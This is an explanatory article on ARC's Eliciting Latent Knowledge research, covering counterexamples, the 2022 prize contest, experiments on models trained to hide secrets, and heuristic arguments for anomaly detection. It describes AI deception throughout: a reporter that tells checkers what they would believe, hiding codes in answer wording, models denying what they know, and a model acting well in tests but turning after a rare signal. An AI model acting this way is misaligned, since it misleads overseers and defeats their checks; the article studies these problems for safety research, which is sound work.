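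ARC did not expect a real mismatch to be as neat as people thinking in terms of solid objects while the AI represents the world as atoms. It was more worried about a mess like the inside of a large language model, where some of the calculations make sense to people and many do not. ARC was also unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty comes from this problem, and wrote that it could be 50% or 5%.

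All these strategies change the examples and labels but don't restrict how the reporter produces its answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that such methods can't guarantee honesty. In one of their examples, an AI system reads temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather. The developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so their feedback can't depend directly on it. Suppose whoever checks the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method doesn't favour any one system over others that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that says what the checker would believe. If the checker also makes mistakes during training, and these are regular enough to learn, every fully capable system will give the checker's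 answers.

The proof assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so the problem arises even without an ontology mismatch. But the proof doesn't show how likely dishonesty is. Real training may be more likely to produce some systems than others that perform equally well, and the builder's next strategies are meant to exploit this.

### Penalties on the reporter

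The builder can add to the loss a penalty that depends on how the reporter works, chosen to be larger for the human simulator.

A penalty on complexity seems promising, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor. The training then minimises

total loss = *L* + λ*C*,

where *L* is the loss on the questions, *C* is the reporter's complexity and λ is the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have the same *L*, so the simpler one wins.

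An example with invented numbers shows where this goes wrong. Suppose the human simulator takes 60,000 instructions, however large the predictor is, and the direct translator takes 10,000 plus one for every two variables in the predictor.

| Variables in the predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | Direct translator |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | Neither |
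| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 510,000 | Human simulator |

Above 100,000 variables, the penalty favours the dishonest reporter. A larger λ makes this worse, because it multiplies the dishonest reporter's advantage. The builder could train a separate reporter for each question, so that each translator has less to do. If each translator then needs only one instruction for every hundred variables, the penalty still favours the dishonest reporter, but only above 5 million variables.

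A real translator might grow in this way if the predictor described the world at ever finer levels. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor tracks solid objects, harder if it tracks molecules, and harder still if it tracks atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the growth must eventually stop, because the physical world is finitely complex. The breaker only needs the growth to continue past the point where the preference changes.

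A penalty on computation time gives the builder a better chance. The human simulator has to infer a person's beliefs from the video, even to answer one question. The predictor has already done its reasoning, so the direct translator may be able to look up most of the answer. This advantage could grow as the predictor grows.

The breaker replies that the questions in training may not require much reasoning. If a person's beliefs are easy to work out, simulating them takes a fixed amount of time, while a translator for a huge predictor may have to look at trillions of variables. The builder could add difficult puzzles to the training data, but some puzzles would not help. For example, if the answer depends on an encrypted message, neither reporter can read the message. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left "much more hope" than the ones before it. They could not rule out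 that a clever set of questions would make honesty the fastest way to answer, and left that possibility for further research.

Another penalty depends on the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a picture in front of the camera, and the picture tears an hour later. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also worked out whether the picture will tear, because that affects what people will believe. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for using results the predictor reaches late, and for doing a lot of calculation of its own.

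This fails if what people will believe is settled before what happens. A very careful robber might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. In this case it reports that the diamond is safe, even though the robber then steals it.

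The builder can also exploit the direct translator's dependence on one particular predictor. The direct translator might compare the predictor's 38th variable with its 187th to find out whether the diamond is in the room. If the developers rearranged the predictor, the direct translator's answers would become gibberish. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with almost any predictor, and the builder could penalise it for that. But a human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the right predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. The check requires a description of the predictor, which may be very short even if the predictor is enormous, just as a few laws of physics can govern any number of atoms.

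The last penalty is for inconsistent answers. Suppose two robberies are almost identical, but in one of them people notice that the picture hangs slightly crooked. The human simulator reports only that theft, and comparing the answers may make someone suspicious. The breaker imagines a reporter that gives whatever answers will look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such a reporter always exists, since otherwise checking for consistency would be enough to establish the truth. They also thought it might be quick to compute in some cases, because what looks consistent depends mostly on how people think rather than on the predictor's size. They called this argument "very far from watertight".

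### The odds in December 2021

Christiano and colleagues first thought the hard part was finding any loss that favours the direct translator. By the time they wrote the report, several of their penalties did this in the simplest cases, and they no longer knew whether there was one fundamental difficulty or only many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors had different views.

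The researchers thought that plain questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room, might be enough to guide a very powerful AI. People could ask such questions to find out which plans would leave them alive, healthy and free to think for another day. They would choose a plan on that basis, then choose again the next day, when they were a little wiser. Nobody would have to tell the AI now what a good distant future looks like. But people could still go wrong gradually, as they can without AI.

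### The prize contest

At the start of 2022, ARC invited other people to be the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered at least $5,000 for any strategy that handled all the existing counterexamples. A strategy could win without solving ELK, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

This was harder than defeating the counterexamples one at a time, because a strategy had to work in a world that combined them. The only exception was if the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted each other. In this world the predictor is far larger than any human model but has a short description. Tampering can look innocent from start to finish, and nothing people do afterwards will reveal it. ARC doubted that better data alone could ever be enough, and was most interested in ideas that depended on what happens inside the model.

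In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize for a new idea that either looked promising enough or took another new idea to break. The quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

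The most common winning idea, from sixteen people or teams, was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help with this, while a human simulator's answers reveal nothing that isn't already in the video. But a reporter could hide a code in its wording, so that "the diamond is there" means one thing and "there is the diamond" another. ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed this way. Better versions allowed only short answers and checked them against each other. To defeat those, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in answers about facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so these versions won prizes.

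Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the answers. For example, in a series of robberies, the robber might put up the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until in the tenth robbery it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then switches from "stolen", which it gave for the first nine robberies, to "safe", although almost nothing has changed. To penalise this jump, the developers must measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. That won't work if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding "not" can transform a sentence's meaning while barely changing the sentence itself.

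Other winners tried to limit what the reporter could see. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, for example, wanted to compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could still answer questions from it but could no longer reconstruct the video. The breaker pointed out that a simulated person's beliefs may be the best summary, since they leave out everything that people wouldn't understand. ARC wasn't sure that anyone could compute this summary in a reasonable time, and thought that compressing the state made a dishonest reporter's job harder.

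Abram Demski proposed altering the predictor just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, then rerunning the rest of the prediction. If the changed answer is that the diamond is gone, the other answers should change to fit. A dishonest reporter can pass this test by checking one spot in the predictor for tampering. A change at that spot is the smallest one that works, so the developers will end up making it, and the reporter can use it to select which account to give.

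Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed starting with a simple predictor, for which honesty is also simple, and improving the predictor and the reporter together in small steps. At each step, it should be easier to update an honest reporter than to replace it with a human simulator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. The breaker answers that a predictor might start to use a completely different way of thinking, at first only a little. An honest reporter would then need a whole new translator for it, and adding a human simulator could be simpler. The resulting reporter might be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

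In another prizewinning strategy, the predictor could hand part of its work to an AI that reasons like a person. It would have to describe the situation to that AI, and the builder hoped that the truth would be the most useful description. But if the predictor needed the answer to a long calculation, it could describe a room with a computer running that calculation and say that everything depends on the result. The other AI would then do the calculation, and the description would have nothing to do with the vault.

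A popular proposal that ARC listed separately was to extrapolate to better judges. For example, the developers could collect answers from people who had a minute, an hour or a week to study each video, and tell the model how long each person had. After training, they would ask for the answer of someone with a million years. The breaker replies that the model may have learned how the labels were really made. Since nobody ever spent a million years on one, the model might treat the number as a typing error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a similar idea with language models, training them on judgements of varying quality and then asking for what an ideal evaluator would want. This approach may work well on existing models, but ARC's counterexample would still rule it out in the worst case.

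ARC had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or a clear idea of why the problem was hard. It did not find a solution that year. A reviewer later commented on ARC's announcement that, as far as they knew, ELK was still an open problem. By then ARC had published its first paper on heuristic arguments, which followed up on a suggestion in the ELK report that the two reporters might be consistent for different reasons.

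### Experiments on trained models

These rounds didn't require training a model, but other researchers soon began to look for hidden knowledge in real ones. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) briefly describes the early work. In 2022 Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for patterns that track the truth even when the answer can't be trusted. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Using a simple formula, they could often still recover the right answer from activations in the middle layers.

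This is encouraging for the builder because it shows that a model can represent the truth in a readable form while its output is false. But the researchers had introduced the errors themselves and knew the right answers. In ARC's hard cases, nobody knows the right answer, and the model may represent it in a form that no simple formula can extract.

Later experiments used models that deny what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed instructions hidden in encoded text without revealing them. The third knew the user's gender and adapted its advice accordingly, but claimed not to know. A smaller model then acted as an auditor and used various techniques to try to guess the secret.

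When the auditor worked from direct questions, the best techniques for the hidden instructions and the user's gender used only the model's input and output text, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Almost nothing worked well on the secret word. Techniques that read the activations helped in the other two cases, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not show up in the activations at that moment.

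In an earlier version of the experiment, reading the activations had worked much better on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues found that the narrow training had biased the model's activations towards the secret. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, most of the advantage disappeared. They also warn that each secret came from a single short training run. Secrets that develop over long and varied training may be more spread out and harder to find.

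In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese language models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, instead of planting secrets in models themselves. The models often give false answers about these topics but sometimes give true ones, so they must have at least some of the knowledge. The researchers wrote a test with 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. They collected the facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another.

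Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question. After extra training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73%. The examples did not contain the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. It is less clear that the training made the model more inclined to be honest, because ordinary conversation data also helped somewhat. Some techniques may simply disrupt the habit of hiding things. No technique removed all the false answers, but when the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, it could judge whether the answer was true nearly as well as an uncensored model could.

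These results may depend on how easily the models reveal hidden knowledge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success with models that reveal it easily is little evidence of success with stronger ones. When questioned, the paper's own, harder test model gave none of the difficult answers, although the model it was built from had given 71% of them.

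Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a model had become a direct translator. Whoever marks the answers about Tiananmen Square has to know what happened there. A model that reports what it knows and a model that simulates a well-informed historian would give the same answers to those questions. Their answers would differ only on facts that no historian knows, and the researchers could not mark those answers.

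ARC can learn more from a failed test. If a training method leaves a real model hiding something it clearly knows, the breaker no longer has to argue that such a model is plausible. The failure is most useful as evidence when the model came to hide things through ordinary training. If researchers deliberately trained it to keep secrets, the builder can object that no sensible developer would have trained it that way.

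## What are heuristic arguments, and why did ARC turn to them?

In an appendix to the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues described the approach that excited them most, although they could only state it vaguely. A reporter's answers have to be consistent with each other. If it reports that a robber dropped the diamond, it should usually also report that the diamond fell. The direct translator can do this because the predictor's model already contains the rule that objects fall, while the human simulator can do it because it searches for a story that would make sense to a person.

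If developers could trace these reasons, they could tell the two reporters apart even when their answers were identical. Similarly, when a witness's testimony matches all the known facts, a court has good evidence that the witness is honest, until someone finds out that the witness read the police file beforehand.

The hard part was defining a reason. Suppose the model almost always predicts that a diamond in the vault at ten minutes will still be there at eleven. The crudest reason is "just because", which developers check by running the whole model on many inputs. But perhaps one number inside the network represents the diamond's presence at ten minutes, another represents its presence at eleven, and a large weight connects them. Developers can then see that the weight explains the pattern without running the rest of the model. ARC thought that training could favour reporters whose answers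 were consistent for simple reasons, or because of facts about the predictor, but both approaches needed an exact definition of a reason, which ARC didn't have.

### Why not a proof?

A proof is the most obvious kind of reason. A short proof that a network always behaves in a certain way would probably show which parts of the network are responsible. But in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) doubted that anyone could count on formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small models.

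A proof has to rule out every exception. ARC gives the example of a frictionless pool table with fifteen balls on the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and asks how likely it is that most of them will be on the left half twenty seconds later. If the balls are treated as unrelated, each one soon has an almost equal chance of being on either side, so the answer is very close to 50%. A proof of this would have to deal with every arrangement in which the balls' movements are related. For example, if all the balls start moving almost exactly parallel to the centre line, each in its own lane, they will never collide and will all stay on the left. The same kind of estimate for a much larger physical system would be badly wrong if the system gave rise to life, so a proof would have to show that life is rare.

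A large network also has very many parts that could interact in unexpected ways, and it has too many inputs to check them all. A model that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs.

Developers can test a sample of inputs. If a program gives the same output on 1,000 random inputs, that is more convincing than any informal argument that it should. But the test works just as well on a program scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell how it works. It can't show why the program gives that output, which is what ARC wanted to know about its two reporters.

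ARC turned to heuristic arguments because they might provide a reason to believe a claim without the certainty of a proof. A heuristic argument goes through the structure of a problem step by step, as a proof does, but uses a default guess wherever information is missing. The guess may change in light of a later argument.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long made estimates this way. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and it is extremely hard to prove how common they are. To estimate the number of pairs below a million, someone can start from the fact that about one in every ln *N* numbers up to a large number *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, this is about one in 13.8.

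The presumption of independence means multiplying the chances of two events unless there is some reason to think they are related. The chance that *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime is then 1/(ln *N*)², or about one in 191, so the estimated number of such pairs is *N*/(ln *N*)², or about 5,239.

This is too low, partly because smaller numbers are prime more often. Adding up 1/(ln *x*)² for every *x* raises the estimate to 6,247. The chance that *x* + 2 is prime also depends on whether *x* is prime. If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. But it is also more likely to be divisible by 3. A prime larger than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if *x* leaves 1, then *x* + 2 is divisible by 3. So *x* + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being divisible by 3, compared with 2/3 for a random number, which multiplies the estimate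 by 3/4. The factors for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36, and the product of the factors for all primes is about 1.32. This raises the estimate to 8,248 pairs, and the true number is 8,169.

Such estimates can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the simple method predicts about one pair, and there are four. This doesn't suggest an error in the method, because some intervals are bound to have more pairs than predicted. A wrong estimate is more serious when it comes from an overlooked connection between the numbers. The simple method also predicts about 5,239 pairs of primes below a million that differ by one, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

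A single new argument can greatly change a heuristic estimate, as the cubic case of Fermat's last theorem shows. Treating cubes as randomly scattered suggests that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has about three solutions among numbers up to a million. There are none, which should happen only about 5% of the time. But a formula converts any solution into a larger one, and every large solution must come from a smaller one this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones, and the estimated chance of a solution drops from 100% to zero.

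The simple method did better on Euler's 1769 conjecture that three fourth powers can never add up to another fourth power. The method predicts infinitely many solutions, very far apart. In 1988 mathematicians found some, and the smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The estimated number of pairs grows without limit, so the heuristic argument gives the conjecture a probability of 1, but a proof still looked distant in September 2026. Since 2014 mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, interviewed Weijie Su, an OpenAI researcher who had used an internal version of GPT-6 Astra to lower that bound to 186. Su thought that existing methods could not lower it to 2, however much anyone refined the calculations.

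### A program that weighs arguments

ARC wants to turn this kind of reasoning into an exact procedure. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts the proof if every step is valid. A heuristic estimator would take a quantity *Y* and a set of arguments π₁, ..., πₘ, and return a best guess at its value, written G(*Y* | π₁, ..., πₘ). Like a proof checker, it would not have to invent the arguments. It would always return a number, even if the arguments were weak or contradicted each other.

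For example, let *Y* be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate for *Y* is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an argument shows that the first digit is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. If another shows that the second is 4, it falls back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is 78, the exact value of *Y*.

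Christiano and colleagues listed six conditions that a reasonable estimator should meet, whatever arguments it receives:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times the estimate of *X* plus *b* times the estimate of *Y*.
- Anyone who can prove that *X* is at least zero can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
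- Repeating or rearranging the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related, the estimate of *XY* is the estimate of *X* times the estimate of *Y*.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six. Earlier systems for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, such as MIRI's logical induction, were designed mostly to learn from past answers and would not immediately take a good heuristic argument into account.

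One difficulty is deciding what to assume about the connections an argument leaves out. Suppose five quantities each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and each has a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbour, meaning that the two nearly always rise and fall together. The task is to estimate the variance of the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth plus the fifth. Treating all the other pairs as unrelated gives 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. It is better to assume that the covariance shrinks with distance, to 0.81 at two steps, 0.729 at three and 0.656 at four, which gives about 1.06. But the researchers knew how to fill in the missing covariances this way only for simple patterns of connections.

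A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Someone could deliberately skew the estimate for the twenty digits by showing the estimator only the 8s and 9s. A proof can't do this, because it can only narrow the range of possible answers. The researchers concluded that users of an estimator must be careful with arguments from sources they don't trust.

### Surprise accounting

A good explanation should make a fact less surprising, without being full of coincidences itself. The 2022 paper suggests scoring an explanation π of a fact φ by adding up both kinds of surprise. ARC later called this surprise accounting. In its simplest form, measured in bits, the total is

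−log₂ G(φ | π) + |π|,

where the first part is how surprising the fact still is after the explanation, and |π| is the explanation's length. A lower total is better. One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads.

Suppose a circuit takes ten bits as input and outputs 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would be 1,024 bits of surprise. Someone notices that the circuit's last step takes six intermediate values and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. If those values seem unrelated and each is 1 half the time, a single output has a 63/64 chance of being 1, and 1,024 such outputs have a surprise of only 23 bits. Then someone notices that two of the six values are always opposites, so one of them must be 1, and therefore the output must be too. The explanation lengths in this table are invented.

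| Explanation | Length in bits | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A check of every input | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| The last step needs only one 1 among six values | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| Two of those values are always opposites | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Checking every input proves the fact but doesn't explain it, because each of the 1,024 checks seems to come out right by coincidence. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the length of an explanation is a crude measure, since some steps are more surprising than others.

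### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's plan depends on there being explanations to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the no-coincidence principle: any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. His example is the digits of π, which mathematicians believe, without a proof, to be equally common. If 11% of them were 3s, there should be some explanation.

Christiano and colleagues found the record of heuristic arguments in number theory encouraging. They took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because nobody had an exact standard for what counts as a good argument.

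Chebyshev's bias is one coincidence that turned out to have a reason. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. The squares of odd primes always leave 1. If primes and their powers together split about evenly between the two remainders, the squares fill part of the group with remainder 1, so that group has fewer primes.

In 2025 this bias had been proved only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that the proof also covers the generalised form. The usual proof of the bias also assumes that certain numbers connected with the hypothesis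 have no simple relation to each other.

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so ARC looked for an exact version. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Such a circuit *C* turns a string of 3*n* zeros and ones into another string of the same length. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm *V* that takes a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time, and satisfies two conditions:

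- For every *C* with the property *P*(*C*), there is some π of polynomial length with which *V* accepts *C*.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, and the chance that none of them did would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property therefore almost certainly has some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

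The advice given to *V* describes the structure but doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Given this structure, the chance of the property rises to about 37%, because there are far fewer separate opportunities for it to fail. *V* would have to accept this circuit, although it may not have the property.

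If the conjecture didn't allow the 1% of errors, every circuit with the property would need a short proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* starts from a slightly weaker version, in which the 99% applies only to circuits that lack the property. It proves that even this version, with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger ones.

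Some coincidences need no explanation beyond chance. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, gave the example of facts that take 10 bits to specify and should each have a 1% chance of holding. There are 1,024 such facts, so about ten should hold by luck. The principle applies when far more coincidences occur than this.

The Alignment Research Center expects that nobody could prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks have explanations of the kind it wants, and change direction. Its being true would not be enough for ARC's plan to work, because the plan also needs a way to find the explanations.

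### Should an estimator be able to predict its own errors?

An estimator should use all the information in the arguments it receives. If its errors were predictable from those arguments, it could have corrected them. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried to state this requirement exactly.

In the example with the square roots, the estimate starts at 90. If the first digit turns out to be 0, the estimate falls to 85.5, and if it is 9, the estimate rises to 94.5. The ten possible results average 90, so before the first digit is known, the best estimate of the next estimate is also 90. In general, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

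G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

This condition is modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A second condition is that, by the estimator's own estimate, its error on *Y* should be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity made from the same arguments or fewer. Otherwise, adding a multiple of the other estimate could improve the estimate of *Y*.

Both conditions are hard to use because they apply to an estimator's estimates of its own output. A complicated program is hard to reason about, and a programmer could meet the first condition with a trick, by making the program return its current estimate whenever it has to estimate a later one.

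The researchers therefore tried a condition that anyone could check from outside, which they called accuracy. They choose a distribution of problems and a predictor *X*, some quantity that might help with the answer. An estimate *f*(*Y*) is accurate with respect to *X* if

E[(*Y* − *f*(*Y*)) *X*] = 0,

where E is the average over the distribution. If *X* is always 1, this means only that the errors average zero. Someone who always guessed 90 would pass if half the true answers were 80 and half were 100. But if *X* is a quick calculation that usually gives a higher result when the true answer is 100, the errors are correlated with it and the guesser fails.

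An accurate estimator can be too hard to find. Christiano and colleagues proved that finding an accurate linear estimator for the average product of several jointly normal random quantities is #P-hard, even for a small and simple set of predictors. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, for which no efficient method is known. They suspect that finding any accurate estimator, linear or not, is this hard. Approximately accurate estimates are feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but Christiano and colleagues left the general case open.

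In the other test, linear regression on three predictors accurately estimated a matrix's permanent, which is a sum of products of its entries. But the regression's weights are fitted to a whole distribution of matrices, so its estimates can be right on average without following an argument about any particular matrix. ARC wants to explain a particular trained network, and it is not obvious which distribution that network should belong to. Accuracy is easier to test than the two original conditions, but it doesn't capture what ARC wants from an estimator.

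### Two uses

Low probability estimation means estimating the chance of an outcome too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of a billion. A million random tests would miss this 99.9% of the time, but a company that ran a billion tasks a day would expect about one catastrophe daily.

Developers might be able to use a heuristic argument to detect the danger without seeing an example. Suppose the catastrophe happens only if 30 internal switches are all on, each switch is on half the time, and they seem unrelated. The estimate is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. If someone notices that two of the switches almost always agree, the estimate doubles. Developers could use such estimates to decide whether a model is safe, or train the model to lower the estimated risk. This might catch a model that behaves well in tests but would turn against people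 after some rare signal.

The calculation still needs a definition of catastrophe. ARC has considered using a weaker, trusted model to flag catastrophic actions, running it for a long time on each one. This would be too slow to check everything the stronger model does, but the calculation could treat both models as one large network and estimate how often the trusted model would flag an action.

Mechanistic anomaly detection means checking whether a model's behaviour in a new case has the same explanation as its behaviour in trusted cases. In the vault example, developers would collect cases where they are sure the diamond is safe, and explain why the model predicts that the camera will show it. The explanation is roughly that the door stays locked, so the diamond stays on its pedestal and the camera films it. Suppose the system then proposes a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front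 of the camera. The predicted video would look the same, but the old explanation would no longer account for it, so the developers would reject the plan.

This would handle the central case of ELK without a reporter, so nobody would have to find the concept of a diamond inside the predictor or train anything to answer questions honestly. But the developers would learn only that something unusual was going on, and the method might also flag harmless changes, such as a new lock on the door.

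### Objections from people who worked at ARC

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, left thinking the basic idea was a mistake. ARC wanted one formal language for logic and statistics, and he thought it had only found examples that involve both. He pointed out that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that this doesn't mean there is a single theory of chemistry and information.

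Vaintrob partly changed his mind after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him in a new way. Suppose a circuit never outputs all zeros. The reason may be statistical, for example that each output bit depends on only a few input bits. It may also be logical, if part of the circuit checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and outputs a 1 whenever the hypothesis holds. A full explanation then needs a theorem for that part and may need statistics for the rest. Vaintrob now thought a theory of such explanations could be interesting and useful.

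He still expected any very ambitious version to fail. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptographers can build circuits whose surprising behaviour makes sense only to someone with a secret key. The second problem threatens ARC's plans more than its conjecture, which requires only that short advice exists, because a secret key can be short. But developers would have to find the key, and Vaintrob doubted that heuristic arguments would help against deception this well hidden. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by building the explanation as the network trains, so that the explanation can follow each piece of structure as it appears.

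David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He doubted the no-coincidence principle itself, partly because of the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about tables of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed the conjecture, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it.

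His main worry was about facts that a model learns from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the names appear together in the training text. Nothing inside the model explains the history behind this, so ARC would have to accept it as a brute fact. But developers might then accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact too, which would hide the kind of deception that ARC wants to find.

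ARC also can't simply demand the deepest possible explanation. A model may know that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search for better explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's laws and never find the deception. Matolcsi also pointed out that people often explain events by someone's goals. For example, shops have food because the staff want to keep the shelves full. A similar explanation for the vault would be "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond", which is true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the video.

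In a comment on Matolcsi's criticisms, an ARC researcher defended the more modest goal of a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something, even if neither of ARC's two intended uses worked out. Matolcsi replied that even this goal would require an answer to the problem of brute facts. On further thought, the researcher mostly agreed, because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real-world data.

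A researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC had once been willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, it should be able to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Only facts about the outside world would count as brute facts, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well" would be a poor choice because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

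This answers the example of the two names well, because it gives a reason to accept one fact and reject the other. It is less reassuring about whether the plan can work. The researcher acknowledged that the new position makes ARC's programme look much more ambitious, and that separating facts about the data from facts about the model still needs work. ARC had put that problem aside until it could explain networks whose tasks involve no outside data.

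Matolcsi had already said that a single method that explained several different networks on several different tasks would surprise him greatly and give him some hope that it could work on realistic models too. While he was at ARC, the team was trying to explain small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Success on that one task would have impressed him but not settled much.

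## What is ARC trying to do now, and does it still demand the worst case?

When ARC began to study heuristic arguments, it had no standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the standard that an estimate made from a network's weights should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, for the same amount of computation. ARC hopes to do much better than that for trained networks.

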